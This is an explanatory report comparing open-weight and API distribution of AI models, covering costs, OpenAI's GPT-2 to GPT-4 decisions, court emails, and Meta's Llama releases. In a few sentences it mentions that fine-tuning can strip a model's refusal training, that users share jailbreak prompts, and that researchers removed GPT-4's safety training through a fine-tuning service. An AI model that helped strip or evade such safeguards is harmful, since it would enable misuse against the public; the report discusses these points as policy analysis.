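# Open weights or API access: how the major AI developers argued for each, and how their positions diverged

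## What open weights and API access are, and what each lets a developer do

A company that has trained a large AI model can distribute it in two main ways. It can publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Or it can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have built their businesses mainly on API access and subscriptions. Meta became known for publishing weights, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes weights and sells API access to the same models. Since 2019 these companies, governments and researchers have argued over which policy is safer and which does more for competition and research. Much of that argument depends on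 technical facts about what a person can do with the weights and what a provider gives up by publishing them.

### What weights are, and what it takes to run them

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In a 2024 report, NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, describes weights as the numerical values that determine how an input becomes an output. During training, software runs the model on a vast body of text and adjusts these values in response to its errors. Once training ends, anyone who has the weights and the code to run the model has a working model, without needing the training data or the computers used for training.

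Open weights are easier to download than to run, because a machine must hold all of them in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs) to answer at a usable speed. Datasaur, an AI software vendor, calculates that an open model with 744 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about 750 gigabytes. That takes a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, even though the model uses only about 40 billion of the weights for any one token. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. For its predecessor, Kimi K2, *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) gives a hardware cost of $240,000 for sixteen older A100 GPUs. Smaller models need less hardware. The Belgian research institute imec ran Alibaba's Qwen3.6, with 35 billion weights, on an Nvidia desktop machine, though slowly and for one user at a time.

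### What a user can do with the weights

Privacy is the most immediate gain from open weights. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own hardware sends no patient or client data to the model's developer, and NTIA names health care and finance as fields where this matters.

The user can also change the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, which can teach it a language or a narrow job, and it costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) reports fitting an open model with 8 billion weights to fixed customer procedures for $50 to $80, then running it for about one sixty-fifth of Claude Sonnet 4.5's price per token. That ratio assumes a busy GPU, and the worked example below shows how much this matters. Users can also shrink a model by storing its weights at lower precision, prune parts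 of it, or merge it with another.

A developer may train a model to refuse certain requests, but someone with the weights can fine-tune it to remove that safeguard and share the modified model.

Researchers with the weights can examine the numbers a model computes internally as it runs, while an API customer usually sees only the answer. But Marcus argues in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that weights alone are neither transparent nor fully customisable, because they are the end product of a process the user cannot see.

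Finally, the user can keep the model. DeepSeek switched its API from V4 Flash to V4.1 Flash on 10 September 2026. Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor, reports that the old model names still work but now lead to the new model. A customer who had tuned a product to V4 Flash through the API was therefore moved to a different model automatically. imec, which had run V4 Flash on four GPUs in its own data centre that July, can keep using its copy indefinitely.

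### What a provider can do through an API

The DeepSeek switch also shows how API access works for the provider. Every API request passes through the provider's computers under a customer's account, which gives the provider nearly all of its powers. It can log requests and look for patterns of abuse, filter inputs and outputs, suspend an account, fix a fault for all customers at once, or withdraw a model. It can also charge by the token and change the price. DeepSeek, for example, now charges more at peak hours.

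Publishing the weights ends most of this. A hosting site can delete the files, but people who have already downloaded them can share them by other means. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to remove it from. NTIA adds a qualification that both camps tend to omit. Very large models mostly run in commercial data centres, so legal takedown requests may work better against them than against models that can run on a desktop computer.

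Control through an API is also incomplete. Users share "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. A customer can also collect a model's answers and use them to train another model, which is called distillation. NTIA still judges that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall. How much harm this adds, known as the marginal risk, depends on what people could already do with other tools.

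### Forms in between

Much of what companies do falls between a free download and a locked API, and the licence is one place where they set the terms. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, alter and sell the model. Meta's Llama 2 licence requires a company to ask for separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Other licences forbid particular uses. A research licence rules out commercial use, and the developer may send the weights only to researchers it has vetted. Only the law enforces these terms, since a copied model runs equally well for someone who ignores them, and NTIA calls use restrictions hard to enforce.

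Staged release is another compromise. The developer publishes a model's components, or larger and larger versions of the model, one after another, leaving time between releases to look for harm.

Several API providers offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the same API without receiving the weights. The provider can screen the examples, but screening does not prevent all misuse. NTIA cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove GPT-4's safety training.

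A company can also publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. Google publishes the weights of its small Gemma models but not those of its larger Gemini models. The AI Engineer's *Should You Self-Host Inference?* describes a middle option for where the model runs, called managed deployment, in which a provider operates the serving software while the weights and data stay inside the customer's own cloud account.

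### Open weights and open source

Companies often call a model "open source" when they mean that its weights are free to download. The Open Source Initiative (2024), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a stricter definition for AI in October 2024. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, so the developer must release the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and all the training data it can legally share. If it cannot legally share some data, such as medical records, it must describe them in enough detail for someone else to assemble a comparable set.

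When volunteers tried out the Open Source Initiative's definition, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, passed and Mixtral did not. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* presents these results as a trial of the definition, not a certification of the models. Mistral released Mixtral under Apache 2.0, an open source licence that gives users full legal freedom over the weights, but withheld much of what they would need to see how it made them. This combination is normal among open releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable ones and found none that came with the data recipe the definition calls for.

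Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argues that the definition makes no sense because it lets developers keep some training data secret, and training data is the source code of a neural network. The Open Source Initiative answers that requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of medicine. Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, thinks the strict sense of open source matters little, because most users get the savings and control they want from weights alone. He also describes the definition as requiring public training data, which overstates the requirement. His point mostly holds for the dispute between companies, since users' privacy, the permanence of a release and the developer's loss of control all come with open weights, but it does not hold for a scientist who wants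 to know why a model behaves as it does.

### The same work through an API and on rented GPUs

Whether open weights save money depends on the model and, even more, on how busy the hardware is. In July 2026, imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* compared the two options by having AI coding agents attempt 64 software tasks from a public benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, once through the developers' official APIs and once on GPUs running the open weights. The last column below multiplies imec's running times by the on-demand rates in *AI Cloud pricing*, the price list of Nebius, a large GPU rental company. Those rates are $5.40 an hour for an H200 and $8.50 for the newer B200.

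| Model and hardware | Tasks solved | API bill, July | GPU rent, July | GPU rent, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, one H200, 28 minutes | 37.1% | $57.67 | $1.62 | $2.52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, four H200s, 31 minutes | 41.9% | $2.13 | $7.19 | $11.16 |
| GLM-5.2, eight B200s, 101 minutes | 63.3% | $92 | $71.23 | $114.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 62.5% | $98 | none | none |

Renting a GPU is much cheaper than using the API for Qwen3.6, a small model that keeps a single GPU fully used, though it solves little more than a third of the tasks. Its API bill is also higher because Alibaba gave no discount for repeated input. That discount makes DeepSeek's API so cheap. A coding agent resends the whole conversation at every step, so up to 98% of its input is repeated, and around the time of the test DeepSeek charged a fiftieth of the normal input rate for repeats. DeepSeek has since raised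 its prices, but if V4.1 Flash used as many tokens as V4 Flash did, the whole job would cost at most about $9 at peak rates, still less than the rent.

GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, matched a closed model that was near the frontier in July. Renting GPUs to run it was cheaper that month than using either model's API. At Nebius's October rates, renting is more expensive than both, assuming API prices haven't changed. It is still cheaper than GLM's own API for a customer who can find a B200 for less than about $6.80 per hour. Some of the increase between the two columns comes from the change of supplier, since imec's July rates were already below Nebius's. But B200 rents have also risen 120% since January, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

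All these rents assume that the customer pays only for the minutes of the run and keeps the GPUs fully loaded, which few offices manage. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured the cost at lower loads. The cost of a token is the hourly rent divided by the tokens produced in that hour, so each token costs more when the GPU is partly idle. One H100 at $6.98 an hour, serving a small Llama model, produced a million output tokens for $0.31 under heavy load and for $7.60 at one request a second. At that rate Mixtral, which needed two GPUs, cost $15.25 per million, slightly more than Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far more capable model.

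Whether buying hardware is cheaper than using an API also depends on how heavily the hardware is used. By imec's figures, a purchased eight-GPU machine running GLM-5.2 costs less than the API if it is busy at least 15% of the time over five years, before electricity and maintenance. A four-GPU machine running DeepSeek has to be busy 89% of the time. Companies' internal coding tools average 15 to 22% use, according to published measurements that imec cites. According to *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a consumer graphics card processing a million tokens a day would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to pay for itself.

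### How the developers earn their money

When a firm runs those 64 tasks through GLM's API, Zhipu collects the $92. If the firm rents GPUs instead, the rental company gets the money and passes some of it on to Nvidia, and Zhipu gets nothing. Any cloud company can also host a permissively licensed model and charge less than its maker does. A developer's position therefore depends partly on how it makes money. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their income by selling access to their own models, so publishing their best weights would let other companies sell their main product. Coding brings in over 70% of the major model providers' recurring revenue, according to imec, which cites the research firm SemiAnalysis. Mistral, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek also sell access, but they are smaller challengers, and a free release can bring them users and a reputation that would otherwise be hard to win.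 Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so for most of its history in AI, giving a model away lost it few direct sales. Google also relies on advertising, but it rents out cloud computing and sells access to Gemini, so it has reasons both to release weights and to keep them private. Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba rent out the machines on which customers run either kind of model, and Alibaba also runs online shops. Nvidia sells the GPUs, so every company that decides to run an open model itself is a potential customer.

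## OpenAI: from publishing GPT-2 to selling GPT-3 through an API, 2019–2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. When it first argued for keeping a model's weights private, in February 2019, it had no product sales to protect. By 2023 it was selling access to its models and declining to describe how it had built the newest one.

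### GPT-2 in four steps

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a short prompt for several coherent paragraphs. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full weights, the training data and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation of real people online, automated abuse or fake content on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

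Many language researchers thought the alarm over GPT-2 was absurd. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative academic reaction within a day. Some critics thought the model was unremarkable, and some suspected that OpenAI only wanted publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group quoted in ACM SIGAI's *OpenAI* (2019), objected that a respected laboratory was endangering the field's practice of open publication by acting alone.

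The February announcement set no schedule for larger versions, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI adopted staged release in May. MIT Technology Review calls this a revision of the first decision, though OpenAI's later accounts describe February as the first stage. The company then published the model in these steps:

| Release in 2019 | Weights | Share of full model | Credibility score out of 10 |
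|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | none given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found GPT-2's text. The last doubling in the model's size barely raised the credibility score, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for publishing the full model.

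Between releases, OpenAI's staff watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that they had found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was writing code to do so. This talk had declined by mid-May. The people involved knew little about machine learning, and the team attributed their interest to press coverage of OpenAI's announcement.

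This is decent evidence about amateurs but much weaker evidence about governments and organised criminals, who do not discuss their plans on public forums, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. The largest model was also unavailable for most of the nine months, and nobody could tell from the forums whether the delay had prevented any misuse.

OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions, under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and got usable propaganda for each. Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples.

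The text was hard to detect. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time on the full model's output, but OpenAI estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. Most posts on any platform come from people, so even a small error rate wrongly flags many human posts. If a site received a million human posts and 10,000 machine-written ones, and the detector erred equally often on both, a 95% accurate detector would catch 9,500 of the machine posts but wrongly flag 50,000 human ones, while a 99.9% accurate detector would wrongly flag 1,000.

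OpenAI published the full weights in November 2019 even though it had found that the text was convincing, that extremists could adapt the model, and that detection was inadequate. A judgement about marginal risk tipped the decision, although the company did not use the term. The full model was only slightly more persuasive than the version already released, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and withholding the weights no longer kept the capability scarce. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights, and students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

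OpenAI probably did not delay the full release of GPT-2 to protect a product. It created a for-profit arm in March 2019 and took a billion dollars from Microsoft that summer, yet it gave the full model away in November. The accusation that OpenAI was seeking publicity fits the timing better, but if it had wanted only publicity, it would have had little reason to recruit four outside research teams and publish results that made its own model look dangerous.

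### The reasons for an API, tested

Seven months later, in June 2020, OpenAI began offering its best model, GPT-3, to selected customers through an API instead of releasing its weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that the company had once withheld a text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell one to businesses.

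In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have used the weights, whereas an API would make the models available to small companies too. An API also let OpenAI respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access, while it could not take back published weights.

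OpenAI was open about its need for money, and the argument was sound because donors could not have paid for what it planned to build. By OpenAI's count, it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors while it was a non-profit (Fortune, 2024). In December 2018, Musk emailed Altman that the laboratory needed "billions per year immediately" (reproduced in Internal Tech Emails, *Musk v. Altman begins*). Sales also mattered for securing investment. Musk's lawyers claim in a court filing that Microsoft told Altman OpenAI had to generate $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion (quoted in Heath, 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*).

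A company can publish its weights and still sell access, as DeepSeek does, but other hosts can then undercut its prices. The commercial argument for keeping weights private is stronger now than in 2020 because others can host an open model more cheaply, so OpenAI would lose more by publishing its best one. This argument concerns OpenAI's interests, and whether the public benefits depends on what the company does with the money.

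OpenAI's weakest argument was about GPT-3's size. At two bytes per weight, the model filled 350 gigabytes, or eleven of the 32-gigabyte GPUs then common in data centres, so few small firms could have run it. That was a good reason to offer an API but not to keep the weights private, because a cloud company could have downloaded them and sold access to small firms, and universities with large computers could have studied them. The argument also didn't apply to the smaller GPT-3 models, which OpenAI sold access to and kept private too. In July 2022 BigScience, a research project coordinated by Hugging Face, published BLOOM, an open model of about GPT-3's size.

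OpenAI's claim no longer works as an argument against publishing weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has sixteen times as many weights as GPT-3 and anyone may download it, while a small firm that can't run an open model itself can pay a hosting company to do so. OpenAI's point about convenience still holds, since most small customers are better off using an API than owning GPUs that sit idle.

Misuse was the reason that did support keeping weights private. If nobody can predict how people will use a model, it is prudent to keep the ability to change the terms of access, which only the API allowed. But OpenAI had little evidence of harm, having found almost none when it monitored GPT-2, so the argument depended on what more capable models might do. Awkwardly for OpenAI, Solaiman and colleagues had also warned in 2019, when writing about GPT-2, that a public, easy-to-use API for generating text at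 scale could let unskilled people do harm that they couldn't manage with raw weights.

OpenAI's answer was to control who used the API and for what. How well that worked depended on the controls.

### What became of the application review

In 2020, developers with access to GPT-3 could experiment with it, but they had to pass a "mandatory production review" before launching a product. OpenAI considered whether it supported the type of use, how risky the application was, who the end users were, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. It looked hardest at how open-ended the product was. OpenAI considered tools that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt especially easy to abuse. Developers could lower the risk by keeping a person in the loop, filtering the output, limiting its length or confining the product to one topic. OpenAI said it would cut off applications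 that caused harassment, deception, radicalisation or spam, and those with too few safeguards.

OpenAI ended the waiting list for most developers in November 2021. In March 2023, when it put the model behind ChatGPT on the API, it announced that it had dropped its pre-launch review of applications because its automated monitoring had improved. OpenAI had released ChatGPT itself in November 2022, letting anyone ask for almost any text. Its 2020 rules had treated a similar kind of application as the riskiest.

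The change has a reasonable defence. OpenAI could not have checked every application by hand as the number of developers grew, and a reviewer sees only what a developer promises, while monitoring catches what customers actually do. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT, unlike the original GPT-3, to refuse many harmful requests. Still, in 2020 the company had offered advance approval as evidence that an API was safer than open weights, and it then came to rely on detecting misuse after it happened, at its own discretion. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on the board that dismissed Altman for a few days in November 2023. In her deposition, McCauley agreed that one of the board's concerns was Altman's failure to disclose that GPT-4 had been tested in India without review by the joint safety board.

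The rest of the misuse argument still holds, but more narrowly. In 2020, someone OpenAI denied access had no comparable model to use. Now they can download an open model that may be nearly as good, so restricting access protects the public only to the extent that OpenAI's model can do harmful things the open ones can't.

### Microsoft's licence

On 22 September 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that it would license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services, while other customers would keep their access through the API. The licence was consistent with OpenAI's argument about money, and also with its argument about size, since Microsoft was one of the few companies that could easily run the model. But licensing GPT-3 to a paying partner undercut the impression that OpenAI was keeping it behind an API solely because it trusted nobody else with the model.

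According to the filing by Musk's lawyers, Microsoft quietly invested another $2 billion in March 2021 and replaced its licence to a single model with the right to commercialise any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, except artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities. Three months later, Microsoft released GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant and its first product to use OpenAI's technology. The 2023 agreement extended Microsoft's rights to all of OpenAI's intellectual property, including work from before the partnership, but still excluded AGI. Musk's lawyers had reason to portray these deals unfavourably, but the broad sequence matches what OpenAI and Microsoft announced.

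### Silence about GPT-4

Through GPT-3, OpenAI had published papers explaining how it built its models, even when it withheld the weights. It stopped in March 2023 with the GPT-4 technical report, which gave detailed test results but left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models.

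In an interview with The Verge the week GPT-4 was released, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said competition was a more pressing reason than safety for withholding details of the model. GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build, he explained, and many other companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to matter more as models improved. Going further than the GPT-4 report, he also said OpenAI had been wrong to publish its work so openly in its early years, because it made no sense to open-source something as powerful as AGI would be. He expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years. It is still disputed, and OpenAI itself published new open weights, the gpt-oss models, in 2025.

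Safety is a less direct reason for withholding methods than for withholding weights. Knowing how many GPUs trained GPT-4 doesn't help a fraudster write phishing emails, but it does help a rival laboratory build a similar model. Secrecy about methods therefore improves safety mainly by slowing other developers down, which also protects OpenAI's lead. An outsider can't tell from the decision alone whether safety or competition motivated it. The drawbacks were easier to see. For example, researchers who didn't know what the training data contained couldn't check whether it included the questions OpenAI used to test GPT-4.

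Musk had been complaining about OpenAI for some time. Fortune (2023) quoted his objection that it was meant to be an open source non-profit and a counterweight to Google. By then he had his own reasons for wanting OpenAI to look bad, but its practices did not match its name.

### What the messages in Musk v. Altman add

Musk first sued in February 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI of taking his donations and then abandoning the non-profit's purpose, which he claimed included creating open source technology. Altman denied this in court and testified that Musk had at one point demanded a 90% stake, according to Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026). A jury rejected the suit, as Tabios (2026) reported on 19 May in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI was right to close its models,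 but the dispute made many private messages on the subject public.

In January 2016 Sutskever sent Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, an email that OpenAI later released in its own defence. He wrote that if safe AI proved harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build unsafe AI. He therefore argued that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". In the meantime, sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment.

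TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* took this to mean that openness had mostly been a recruiting tactic. OpenAI says that Musk knew from the start that the company would become closed, and that it had to raise billions to pursue its mission at all. Both accounts are partly right. Sutskever had a safety argument for secrecy more than four years before OpenAI sold anything, so the company did not invent it to protect its revenue. But people who saw openness as useful for hiring, and planned to drop it, were not committed to it in the way outsiders reasonably assumed.

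On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed the board to propose that OpenAI build and release a language model with roughly GPT-3's capability that could run on consumer hardware. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, published the passage from the court record. Stability AI, a London start-up, had become famous that summer with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), it had planned to offer the model through its own servers first, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Altman wrote that a release by OpenAI would help discourage others from releasing models of similar power and make it harder for new efforts to get funded.

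A start-up that wants to train and give away a GPT-3-class model will struggle to persuade investors that the result will be valuable if a better-known company already gives one away. OpenAI would have lost little by releasing such a model. According to Toner's deposition, the board had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 that summer, so a GPT-3-class model was already a generation behind.

Other messages from 2022 suggest that this thinking went beyond one email. Sutskever wrote to Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, that the company was treating open source as a sideshow and was "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Murati wanted to get OpenAI's technology to as many developers as possible, to set standards, keep its lead and reduce competition. She objected to rushing a release within a couple of weeks just because Stability was about to publish something similar.

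Altman's email is strong evidence that he saw open weights as a competitive tool, to use when they would hurt rivals more than OpenAI. It also conflicts with what OpenAI had told the public two years earlier. If a GPT-3-class model could run on a home computer, size was no longer an obstacle to releasing it. And if Altman was willing to release one, he can't have thought that OpenAI needed to be able to withdraw access at that level of capability.

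The email doesn't show that the misuse argument of 2020 was a pretense, since two years of experience with GPT-3 could have changed Altman's view of how dangerous such a model was. He wrote that the release "helps" to discourage rivals, so he may have had other motives too, and the passage is only part of a longer discussion with the board. The email also doesn't explain the GPT-4 decision, which concerned a much more capable model. OpenAI didn't carry out the plan at the time. It published no language model weights in 2022, 2023 or 2024, and by the time it did, Meta had been giving away models better than GPT-3 for two years.

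## Meta: the case for open weights in the Llama releases, 2023–2025

In October 2022, Altman suggested giving away a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, and he saw Stability as the rival. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released such a model first. Within two years it was the best-known American publisher of open weights, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had published a long defence of the policy.

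### The first LLaMA and its leak

In November 2022, before the first Llama release, Meta researchers published Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, along with a public demonstration. Galactica cited papers that didn't exist and produced text on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta shut the demonstration down after three days, according to Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*.

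Meta was more careful with its next family of models, LLaMA, which ranged from 7 to 65 billion weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, Meta offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta argued that few researchers could afford to train large models, so few could study why they produced bias and misinformation, but it restricted access to prevent misuse. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, explained the restriction more bluntly on X, writing that people "threw vitriol at our face" the last time Meta had made a model available to everyone.

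LLaMA was important because it was small for its ability. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper describing the models, reported that the 13-billion-weight version ran on a single GPU and beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth as many weights. OpenAI's 2020 argument about size therefore no longer applied to models of GPT-3's ability.

Meta lost control of the weights after a week, when someone posted them on the anonymous forum 4chan as a BitTorrent download on 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta sent takedown requests, and at least one copy disappeared from the code-hosting site GitHub, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, but the torrent kept circulating. Vetting the recipients of a downloadable file only works if all of them keep it private, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs,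 later said that the restrictions had felt "a bit like Swiss cheese".

Some security researchers predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing. In June the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) sent Zuckerberg a letter signed by its chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley. They accused Meta of failing to assess the risk of a leak it should have expected. They also asked ChatGPT and LLaMA to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needed money. ChatGPT refused, but LLaMA wrote it.

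The senators showed that LLaMA had weak safeguards, but they had little evidence of harm. Their main example of misuse was people automating their conversations on Tinder. More worryingly, GNET (2023), a research network that studies extremism online, found that far-right users of 4chan had used the leaked model to build chatbots that imitated victims of violence and played on stereotypes. Nobody measured whether these chatbots reached or persuaded anyone whom existing propaganda would have missed, so the marginal risk remained unknown. The senators also acknowledged that open models could help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating AI.

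Inside Meta, the leak strengthened the case for openness. LeCun told Goldman that people who thought the model could support a whole industry had asked the company to publish it properly. Meta's leaders debated the next release in weekly calls. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental research laboratory, wanted to publish. Other executives asked how Meta could charge for something customers were used to getting free, and what the legal consequences would be if someone used the model for a hacking spree. Zuckerberg decided to publish.

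### Llama 2 and the limits in its licence

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and commercial use, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. In the announcement, Meta (2023) argued that open models would give businesses and researchers tools they could not build themselves. It also claimed that openness was safer because thousands of outsiders could test the models and help fix problems. Meta pointed to more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA, and to its experience with React and PyTorch, two widely used free software tools it had created. These examples were good evidence of demand but didn't support the safety claim. If an outsider reports a flaw, Meta can publish a better version, but it can't make people who have the old one switch.

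The licence also protected Meta's business. Under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, the 700-million-user limit counted only the month before the release, so it applied to companies that were already that large but not to a start-up that later grew past it. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, noted that Snapchat had 750 million monthly users and that forecasters expected TikTok to exceed 834 million that year. The clause had no obvious safety purpose, since large companies are better able than most to manage a model responsibly.

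The licence also forbade using Llama 2 or its output to improve a rival language model, and an attached policy banned uses such as warfare, spam and fraud. Andrew Cornwall of the research firm Forrester told Robison that Meta wanted to become the default provider and make it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price. Altman had seen the same use for a free model in his 2022 email, although he wanted to discourage start-ups and Meta was targeting companies ahead of it.

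### Llama 3.1 and Zuckerberg's letter

On 23 July 2024, Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, using over 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) called it the first frontier-level open source model, which was close to the truth. *The State of the Art Is Open* compared it with GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an Nvidia model on 16 public benchmarks. Llama led or tied on seven, although differences in method made two of those results unreliable. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), made the narrower claim that its quality was comparable to leading models such as GPT-4, which was then sixteen months old.

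Meta now allowed developers to use Llama's output to improve other models, including through distillation from the 405-billion-parameter version. The *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* kept the 700-million-user clause. Meta also admitted that the average developer would find the largest model hard to run. To fit it on a single server, Meta had to shrink each weight from two bytes to one, which cut the model from 810 gigabytes to 405.

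On the same day, Zuckerberg published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which began with the history of Linux, the free operating system. Large technology companies once sold their own closed versions of an older system, Unix, and few people expected a free alternative to catch up. Linux spread because it cost nothing and developers could change it, and it now runs most cloud servers and Android phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way. Llama 2 had been a generation behind the best models, Llama 3 was competitive with them, and he expected future Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. He then argued that open models would be good for developers, Meta and the world.

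Zuckerberg argued that open weights suit developers because organisations want to fine-tune and distil models using their own data, and don't want a supplier that can change the model, its price or its terms of use. He said many can't send confidential data to another company. They also want low costs, and he claimed that running the largest Llama model on one's own infrastructure cost about half as much as using GPT-4o. He added that they want to invest in the technology that will become standard, and he believed open models were improving faster than closed ones.

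The points about control and privacy were sound, because they follow directly from having the weights. The price claim was shakier, because Zuckerberg didn't specify how heavily the hardware had to be used. If his figure assumed a fully loaded server, a customer using half its capacity would have paid about the same per token as for GPT-4o and would also have had to run the server.

Mark Zuckerberg wrote that his experience building apps for Apple's phones was a major reason he supported open AI (Shibu, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*). Apple charges developers fees and can block features it dislikes, and he didn't want another company to have similar power over the AI in Meta's products. He argued that giving Llama away would do Meta little harm, because Meta didn't make money from selling access to models, and competitors would always be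 too close behind for publishing any one model to give up a large lead. He also expected outside developers to improve the tools around Llama, as they had improved the server designs Meta published through its Open Compute Project, which had saved it billions of dollars.

Zuckerberg argued that open models would be good for the world because they would spread the benefits of AI and prevent a few companies from controlling it. He also believed they would be safer than closed ones, and that closing American models wouldn't keep them from China.

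Zuckerberg was unusually frank about Meta's commercial interests, and his reasoning was coherent. CJR's *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?* (2024) added that Meta, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had no cloud business through which to sell AI, so it gained from having every cloud company host Llama. Doubters quoted in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) thought Meta favoured openness because it had entered the market late and wanted to break up a market that others led. Both explanations make the policy depend on Meta's market position, since a company has less reason to give its models away once it sells access to them or has a lead worth protecting. Zuckerberg's forecast that Llama would become the best model in the industry was therefore in tension with his reasons for publishing it, unless its lead was going to be small.

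### How far Llama resembles Linux

Anyone can read Linux's source code, find the cause of a fault and submit a fix, but Llama's users get the weights without the training data. Meta said it trained Llama 2 on public datasets and no Meta user data, according to CIO Dive, while Goldman wrote that the training data included material from Facebook and Instagram. Outsiders can't check which account is right because Meta hasn't published the data.

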